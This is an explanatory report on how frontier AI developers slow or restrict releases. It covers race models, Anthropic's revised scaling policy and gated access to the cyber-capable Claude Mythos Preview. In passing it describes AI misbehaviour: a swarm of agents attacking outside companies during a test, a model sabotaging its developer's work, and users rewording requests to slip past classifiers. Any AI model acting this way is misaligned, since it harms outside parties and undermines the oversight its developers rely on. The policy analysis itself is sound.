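# Slowing the release of frontier AI models: joint restraint, restricted access and the removal of capabilities

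## The ways an AI company can slow a release, and the cost of doing so alone

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The abilities that make a new model worth paying for are often the ones that make it dangerous. For example, a model that finds security flaws for people who repair software will also find them for attackers. In 2026 leaders of these companies began to argue publicly for slower development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies hold back the growth of abilities until safety work could keep up.

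Unilateral restraint means slowing down without any assurance that rivals will do the same. A company that does this risks losing customers, and another developer may release the dangerous model anyway. In a coordinated slowdown, or pacing, several developers limit their speed together under conditions that others can check, but somebody has to negotiate the conditions and do the checking. Meanwhile, the companies have relied on the easier measure of letting only chosen customers use their riskiest models.

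In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures that called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thinks the answer to his question, "what would you do with the extra time?", is different with today's models.

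### Where each form of restraint acts

A company can slow a release at any stage from pretraining to general release. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model acquires its basic abilities. Further training then shapes how it answers and acts. The company can start using the model for its own work, known as internal deployment, well before general release, when any paying or registered user can get access.

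Delaying training is the most thorough option, because a model that does not exist cannot leak or be misused. But it holds up only the next model, while existing models stay on sale and research continues. When Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, its smaller-scale research continued, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. A company may come out of a delay with better methods and so win back some of the lost time.

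A company can also train a model and then wait before using it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. The wait slows recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Safety research is exempt, and the critical blog Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker* that the company itself decides what counts as safety research.

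A company that delays a release keeps the model from outside users and forgoes the revenue they would have brought in. It can still use the model internally for months, including to write code for the model's successor, so a late release is poor evidence that development has slowed. Delay also does not protect against theft of the model or misbehavior by the model during the company's own tests.

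Gated access means giving a model, or its riskiest abilities, only to users the company has vetted, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. An earlier name for the idea is structured access, which Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, defined as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user and compared to a keycard that opens only some rooms of a building. Controls on use determine who may do what with the system, and controls on modification and reproduction stop users from altering or copying it to get around those rules. Laboratories that print DNA to order work similarly, screening each order before they fill it. OpenAI also allowed some uses of its language model GPT-3, banned others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. The company and its approved customers still have the full model under gated access, so the protection is only as good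 as the vetting and monitoring.

Critics of structured access object that it concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. Shevlane accepts this concern but responds that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. He adds that giving everyone a copy would not distribute that power either, because each user would be free to use the system but have no say over how others use it. His response depends on how good the outside rules are, and a company that restricts access to a model before such rules exist is itself deciding who benefits.

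A classifier with fallback restricts requests rather than people. A separate system checks each request and sends any that it flags as risky to a weaker model. Most customers can still use most of what the product offers. However, the stronger model keeps its dangerous ability, and a user can reach that ability by wording a risky request so that the classifier misses it. When the classifier flags harmless requests by mistake, the company loses goodwill because customers receive worse answers than they paid for.

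Capability removal, sometimes called de-featuring, means weakening, training out or switching off an ability for every user. Shevlane gives the example of a developer that leaves medical texts out of the training data to prevent a model from giving diagnoses, and points out that the developer could instead refuse access to anyone who wants the model for that purpose. It is hard to remove one ability without weakening others. In 2019 OpenAI at first released only smaller versions of its model GPT-2, believing they would write less convincing fake news, but they were also worse at nearly everything else. Removal also takes the ability away from defenders, such as the people who repair software. If the company removes the ability after pretraining, it may still have the unweakened version for its own use.

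Withdrawal means taking a released model off the market. It stops new use but doesn't undo past harm, and customers lose a model their products depend on. It works only while the model is kept on the company's own servers. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so the company can't shut it off, and users can retrain a copy to restore whatever the developer removed. Publishing the parameters therefore means giving up gating, filtering and removal as well as withdrawal.

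### What slowing alone costs

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, distinguish the direct expense of careful development, in staff, testing and time, from the loss of a first-mover advantage. The first company to market can lock in customers and secure scarce hardware, data and talent before its competitors. They concede that late arrivals in other industries sometimes do better because they can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes, and that a company loses little by waiting where this is true.

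Frontier AI companies have close competitors, so even a short delay can lose a company much of its lead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Anthropic, which in February 2026 had dropped an earlier promise to pause alone, has an obvious interest in making its sacrifice sound large. But it also warned investors in its share prospectus, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

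A small table with invented numbers shows how this cost affects decisions. Two companies, A and B, share a market worth 12. If they move at the same speed, they earn 6 each. If one slows and the other races, the racer earns 10 and the slower company earns 2. If either company races, each also faces an expected loss of 3 from a possible disaster, since one reckless developer is enough to cause it.

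| Invented payoffs, expected disaster loss 3 (A's payoff first) | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 6, 6 | −1, 7 |
| A races | 7, −1 | 3, 3 |

If company B slows, company A gets 7 by racing and 6 by slowing. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and −1 by slowing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 3 each when they could have had 6 each by slowing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises do not help, because each company gains by breaking its promise even if it is certain the other will keep its own.

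Now suppose that the expected loss is 5 and leave everything else as it was.

| Invented payoffs, expected disaster loss 5 (A's payoff first) | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 6, 6 | −3, 5 |
| A races | 5, −3 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to slow if B slows, because it gets 6 instead of 5, but it still prefers to race if B races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Mutual restraint can last if the companies trust each other, and a race can last if they do not. Askell and colleagues weight each payoff by the probability that the other side cooperates. By that rule, A should slow only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that B will too. If A lost less by slowing alone, ending with 0 instead of −3, it would need to be only 50 per cent sure. Askell and colleagues call this factor low exposure. The other conditions they list for cooperation are high trust, a large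 shared gain from restraint, a small gain from cheating, and a large shared loss if everyone cheats.

The dilemma becomes an assurance game when a company's own expected loss exceeds 4, the extra profit from racing alone. Harm to others counts only to the extent that the company cares about it or the law makes it pay, so liability and regulation can change the game without changing anyone's beliefs. Beliefs about the loss also matter. If A estimates it at 5 and B at 3, B will race whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will race too.

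People disagree about which game the companies are in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, from July 2026, describes a situation in which everyone may be safer slowing together, but any company that slows alone risks defeat. That is true in both tables. To tell which one applies, we would need to know whether a company would still race against rivals that had verifiably slowed, and we can't infer that from a statement that nobody can stop alone. Researchers who study races between states have had the same argument. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) recounts how some of them came to describe the race as a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game, arguing that racing makes great-power war and loss of control more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing also makes opponents more likely to race, which a table of simultaneous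 choices cannot show.

### What the race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, in which teams can trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival winning. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers losing as bad as disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all *n* teams settle on a safety level of μ/(*en*), or on complete safety if that figure is 1 or more.

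When μ = 1 and enmity is full, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the probability of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it rises to 80 per cent. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero. If two teams at full enmity know both capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front.

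That model has a single finish line, whereas companies release one AI system after another and can respond to each other. Repeating a game can create a dilemma that a single round lacks. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both choose the unsafe option score 2 each in a round, and two who both choose the safe one score 1 each, so the unsafe pair does better in any one round. Over a whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding a final loss. The safe pair therefore does better once the chance of that loss exceeds about 13 per cent, even though the unsafe choice scores more in every round.

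*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The risk of a disaster, which would end both firms' profits, depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. In the main model, racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low. When the risk is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable, much as in the assurance game. When it is high, pacing is still stable but an all-out race is not.

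The boundaries depend on *g*, the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed; α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit; and β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Pacing becomes possible once the effective danger reaches (1 − *g*)(α − β), and the race stops being stable above (1 − *g*)α. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, because firms then give up less growth by pacing. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example between them, with an effective danger of 0.9. Two tied firms earn 0.40 per unit of their starting profit if they pace together, and about 0.34 if they race. A firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 if it slows while its rival keeps racing, about 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing at once.

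In the invented tables, one company slowing alone does nothing to reduce the danger, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it can. The danger in their model depends on the leading company, so a leader that slows reduces it until a rival catches up, while a follower that slows has no effect on it. When the danger is great enough, this temporary reduction is worth losing the lead. If the gaps between American companies are as narrow as Amodei says, a leader slowing alone can reduce the danger for a few months at most.

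Fudenberg and Koh's result about secrecy seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues. They find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models until deployment. A longer lag lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before the other notices, and at middling danger pacing survives only if the lag is short. The results differ because firms can use what they know about a rival differently in each setting. In a single race, a firm can only decide how many corners to cut, whereas in a continuing race it can respond to a rival's breach by speeding up, and the prospect of that response keeps both firms slow. The companies' present situation looks more like the continuing race, which is a reason to care about what they run internally as well as what they sell.

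### Why gated access is cheaper

This example goes back to the first table, with an expected loss of 3, and assumes that B releases everything to everyone. A can do the same, pause, remove the riskiest ability from its model, or offer that ability only to vetted customers. The earnings are again invented.

| A's choice while B holds nothing back | A's earnings | A's payoff after expected loss | Cost of acting alone |
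|---|---|---|---|
| Race and release everything | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Gate the riskiest ability | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Remove the riskiest ability | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Pause | 2 | −1 | 4 |

A loses most from a pause, because it falls behind across its whole business. If A removes an ability instead, it keeps its ordinary customers but loses those who wanted that ability. If A gates the ability, ordinary users get the same product as under removal, while vetted customers pay for it with the ability included. A keeps their fees, remains their supplier, and learns from their use how the ability performs and fails. Gating one ability is better for A than removing it, as long as vetting costs less than those customers bring in. Gating an entire model can cost more than removing an ability, because A also gives up its ordinary sales.

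Low exposure also makes gating easier to agree on. Suppose both companies gate and again earn 6 each, and gating halves the expected loss to 1.5, leaving each with 4.5. A company that defects earns 7 but brings back the full loss of 3, and ends with 4. Gating is therefore an assurance game at a level of danger that made a pause a prisoner's dilemma, and each company needs to be only about 67 per cent sure that the other will gate. Both are still worse off than if they had paused, with 4.5 each instead of 6, because half the danger remains.

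The result depends on the assumption that gating removes half of the expected loss. If it removed less than a third, a company would again gain by breaking ranks, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. Gating works against misuse by outsiders but does far less about what happens inside a company before release. In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down, both involving dangers that can arise before customers have access: AI's growing role in building its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked outside companies during a test.

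## February 2026: Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

In September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay new models, even if it had to do so alone, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. It dropped this promise in February 2026. Its reason was that slowing alone would put it at a disadvantage while others raced, as in the payoff tables above.

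### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The policy covered catastrophes that a model causes directly, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's laboratory biosafety levels, and put its models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic had to have protections against theft before it trained a level 3 model, and protections against misuse before anyone, including its own staff, used it.

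To avoid crossing a level by accident, Anthropic promised to test a model each time its effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch later improvements. Effective compute is the amount of computing a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. The company aimed for the tests to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the dangerous level, so that a fourfold jump between tests would not reach it. If a test triggered a warning and the protections were not ready, training would stop. If the model had already crossed the line, Anthropic would lock away its parameters and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had.

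In the first version, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own. It could imagine loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help stop.

The second version, from October 2024, was looser, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. A footnote, still present in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to, because Anthropic would be adding little to the total risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how high that risk was and press the US government to act. The promise to pause alone had therefore been conditional for 16 months before Anthropic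 dropped it, although the main text still committed the company to pausing training.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own commitments still include the level 3 protections it switched on in May 2025, such as filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The policy moves protection against theft by the best-equipped governments to the recommendations for the industry, along with the duty to make a strong case that a very advanced model is safe. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

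An appendix sets out when the company would still delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could produce two years' worth of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no rival soon will | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
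| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Rivals are close and at least one of them is careless | No delay required |

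The last row isn't in the appendix, but it follows from the others, and it describes the race that Anthropic says it is worried about. The bar for counting a model as highly capable is also very high. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Progress at double that rate would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. A model could be dangerous in other ways long before it sped up research that much.

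Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. One of the first goals was to launch ambitious research projects on information security. By April, Anthropic had launched them and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Launching a project is easy, so the later goals will be a better test.

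Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all of the company's public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk, and it must explain why the benefits justify the remaining risks. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must approve it. Anthropic is required to bring in an outside reviewer only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits a lot of important information.

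### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one stops and the rest carry on, it says, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, made the same case in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, saying that if Anthropic stopped training frontier models while others went ahead, it would not have "any real credibility to talk about risks at all".

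The second part of the argument concerns evidence. Announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had expected its danger thresholds to mark clear moments when it could persuade governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer confidently claim they were safe, but the results did not show that the danger was high. Slower laboratory trials did not resolve this uncertainty, because more powerful models were out by the time the trials finished.

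Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old promise was distorting the company's judgment. He says staff knew that if they found a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would be forced into a damaging pause, and that this created enormous pressure to find otherwise. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls as a result.

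### How well the premises hold up

The claim that pausing alone does not lower total risk is most convincing for misuse. An attacker who cannot use Anthropic's model can use a rival's, if it is as capable and less well guarded. The claim is weaker for accidents that begin inside a company, such as a model sabotaging its developer's work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing such a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 14 per cent, and it falls to just under 10 per cent if one company pauses. The benefit disappears only if the other two respond by taking more risk, raising each one's chance to about 7.4 per cent. For such accidents, Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if rivals become more reckless when it pauses, or if its own safety work is reducing the risk at other companies.

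The new policy does not specify how close those rivals were. Amodei later estimated that the leading American companies are usually a few months apart. Karnofsky says only that some companies not far behind would see a pause as an opportunity, and he declines to name them. The rivals had money to exploit a pause. Transformer reported in the same week as the new policy that OpenAI had raised $110 billion.

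With gaps that small, Anthropic would have lost its place at the frontier if it had stopped for long. Karnofsky thinks that meeting the old policy's higher security standards could have meant pausing for years, and he says the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of needing those standards within two years. But Anthropic could have stopped for a few weeks without losing its place. It could have replaced its open-ended promise with a promise to pause for up to a month or two, for example, but it did not. During a pause, it could also have continued safety research on its existing models, though that research would have become less relevant as rivals advanced.

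It is harder to judge whether a pause would have influenced other companies. Karnofsky thinks it would have made Anthropic look alarmist and helped its competitors raise money and hire. He also thinks a company in the lead has more standing to propose a truce than one that has dropped out. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signaled danger and could have prompted collective action.

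Anthropic's own record gives some support to each side. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy, and some companies also copied its filters for biological weapons. So rivals do follow Anthropic when they have to give up fairly little. A pause would require them to give up far more, and nobody had tried one. Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.0 that it had not yet faced the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses and the others race on.

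The followers may also get some of their speed from copying the leader. Transformer reported that, in the week of the change, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. Holding back a new model would have slowed such copying, a benefit of acting alone that Anthropic leaves out of its argument.

### Does a conditional promise bind?

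A promise that depends on others can still be useful, because in an assurance game an offer to match the others can help get everyone to slow down. The second row of the table describes an offer of this kind. If the other leading companies adopted strong protections, Anthropic would already have committed not to undercut them.

However, one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from this commitment. If every company made the same promise, each could wait for the others without breaking its word. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence about its rivals is strong enough, and Karnofsky admits that it is very hard to know what state competitors' safeguards are in. He describes this part of the policy as a signal of intentions and says that solving the coordination problem would take a different mechanism.

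In later versions, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit (April) and that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover (July). But the freedom to pause does not give rivals and governments a commitment they can rely on in advance, which was the purpose of the 2023 promise.

### The critics and the reply

Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, accepts that the company's logic makes sense on its own terms, but thinks "will not" would be more accurate than "cannot". In his view, the original policy stated a principle for the whole field, that nobody should build what they can't confidently make safe, and Anthropic has now abandoned it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change mainly as a question of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its word. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom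 Mowshowitz quotes, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that he never thought of a voluntary pause as one of its main goals. He accepts that the company is responsible for giving people a different impression. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, said the company was adopting its policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by an early advocate of these policies, also said that they reduced risk partly by making a pause more likely. The first policy allowed amendments, so Anthropic broke no rule by changing it. But outsiders had good reason to count on the promise, and the change makes the commitments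 that replaced it harder to rely on.

Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively but became more favorable, in particular because they think the Roadmap and the Risk Reports make Anthropic more transparent and help compensate for the lost promise. They also already doubted that the company would ever pause. If it had kept the promise and then invoked the footnote, they argue, it would have had an incentive to claim that its contribution to the risk was small. They prefer an open admission to a promise the company would not keep. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their commitments without adding anything in return.

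Their remaining complaint is that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress. The complaint also weakens Karnofsky's point about distorted judgment, because a company tempted to understate what its models can do could hand the decision to outsiders and keep the penalty. Karnofsky answers that there is little experience with such reviews and that it is hard to find reviewers who are independent enough. Anthropic has since given the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review, which partly addresses the complaint.

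### Competitor clauses elsewhere

Ten months earlier, in the April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had written that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

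These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote. OpenAI's clause applies only once a rival has released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic could have acted when a rival was about to build one. But Anthropic had promised to lobby for regulation if it used its exception. Under clauses like these, one company can lower its safeguards because of a careless rival, and the next can then cite both. Standards may fall step by step even though no company wanted to be the first to lower them.

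### The Pentagon dispute

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, in the same week as a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given the company until that Friday to allow the military unrestricted use of Claude. Amodei refused to lift the bans on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Transformer covered both stories without suggesting that one caused the other. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before the ultimatum. Dropping the promise to pause also would not have given the Pentagon what it wanted. The dispute could still have affected the release date, but there is no evidence that it did.

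## April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview goes only to selected organisations

On April 7, 2026, six weeks after dropping its promise to pause alone, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It was the company's most capable model until then, but Anthropic said it did not plan to release it generally. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), introduced a program of the same name in which about 50 organizations would use the model to find and repair security flaws in important software before attackers had a model as capable.

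The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to restrict the model's release. In the model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic wrote that the decision did not stem from the policy and that the company considered catastrophic risks from the model low. Anthropic could therefore have ended the restriction at any time without breaking a promise.

Anthropic staff had been using an early version since February 24, the day the new policy took effect. Before that, they had spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, which Anthropic had not done with earlier models. Anthropic kept the model from the public mainly because it was so good at breaking into software.

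### A leap in finding and exploiting flaws

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's developers do not yet know about) in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest one it found had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked the model for a way to take over a machine remotely, left it running overnight, and had a working attack by morning.

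In one test, models tried to exploit flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos Preview, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test was easier than a real attack because the researchers had left out some of the browser's main defenses. Almost every success used the same two flaws, but Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models when the researchers removed them.

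In outside tests, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would have taken an expert more than ten hours, which no other frontier model had done. But the simulated network had no active defenses, and the model failed at another exercise that imitated industrial control systems. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, concluded that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. Organizations with old software and small security teams were therefore most at risk from such a model, and few of them were likely to be among the first 50 given access.

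Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, and they note that the same improvements make the model better at repairing flaws. If they are right, any company that builds a model good enough at programming will also make it good at hacking, even without intending to. Removing the hacking skill without making the model worse at programming would also be hard.

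### Who got access, and on what terms

Eleven outside organizations joined at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, and they agreed to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

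Anthropic monitored how partners in the program used the model but did not block them. Its classifiers looked for three kinds of use: those that are almost never innocent, such as writing computer worms; riskier work that defenders sometimes need, such as writing exploits; and common tasks, such as searching for flaws. In models for general release, the company planned to block worm writing and most exploit writing.

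On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company looked for organizations whose software many others depend on, and estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included suppliers of power, water, health care and communications, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access.

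### Partners found flaws faster than anyone could fix them

By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first progress report. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

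The evidence is clearest for open-source software, because Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and published a count at each stage.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, by May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated as high or critical | 6,202 |
| Human reviewers had checked | 1,752 |
| Reviewers agreed were real | 1,587 |
| Reviewers agreed were both real and serious | 1,094 |
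| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

The reviewers confirmed that about 62 per cent of the flaws they checked were real and serious. If the same rate applied to the rest, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, of which maintainers had fixed about 2 per cent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted 1,596 flaws, including less serious ones, that Anthropic had reported to 281 projects. Of those flaws, 97 had a confirmed patch.

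Anthropic's explanation is partly reassuring. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many reports were only a few weeks old. Some projects also repair flaws without announcing it, so the count of repaired flaws was probably too low. But Anthropic accepts that too few people were available to do the work. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, asked the company to slow down.

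Companies repairing their own code moved faster because they did not have to persuade anyone else to accept a fix. Customers using Claude Security, a product built on Anthropic's publicly available models, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. So a vetted company can quickly use the model to fix its own software, but the benefit reaches open-source projects only as fast as their maintainers can work. In August, Anthropic responded with $35 million in credits for organizations that help maintainers, announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The credits pay for AI use, which helps if the model can write and test patches, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to trust the patches.

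### OpenAI checks identities instead of choosing partners

OpenAI had started its own program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. On April 14, a week after the Mythos announcement, it said it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, would go first to a smaller group of vetted security companies, organizations and researchers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's much shorter list.

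The two companies gave different reasons for restricting access. Anthropic argued that its model was too dangerous for general release because nobody had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, and that defenders needed time before other companies caught up. It planned to test new safeguards first on a less capable model, Opus 4.7. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that the risk depends on who is using a model as well as on the model itself. OpenAI considered its existing safeguards good enough for broad release and wanted clear criteria, such as proof of identity, to determine who could have access with fewer restrictions. It did not think it right to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

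At the end of April OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users, as it had planned from the start. TechCrunch accused the company of copying the limits it had mocked, but this headline, quoted in the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), overstates the reversal. The two companies' programs did grow more alike, however. On October 6 Anthropic opened its latest Mythos model to applicants through three tiers and moved the Glasswing partners into the highest. The table shows both programs as of November, based on OpenAI's guide to its program, now called Daybreak, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

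| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals for defensive work, but not on the newest and strongest models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | Fewer refusals on the strongest models, and special cyber models for authorized attacks and exploit writing |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, checking whether flaws are real |
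| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized attacks and exploit writing |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

To join Daybreak, an individual must be an adult with a paid account, verify their identity, and sign in with a physical security key, which is much harder to steal remotely than a password. Organizations have to describe their security work and who will do it. Anthropic asks individuals for a government identity document and sometimes a live photo, and asks organizations for their business registration. For Red Team Access, it also asks for evidence of real security work, such as professional certificates or credit for a published flaw. Together with the US government, it reviews every application for Specialized Access.

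Blue, the lower OpenAI tier, unlocks little for advanced requests such as bypassing a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, helped with 1.5 per cent of these requests for ordinary users and 2 per cent for Blue members. OpenAI had switched off the separate filters around the model for Blue members, but it had also trained the model itself to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only to Red members, helped with 95 per cent. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders still met frequent refusals from frontier models, so the difference between the tiers affected their daily work.

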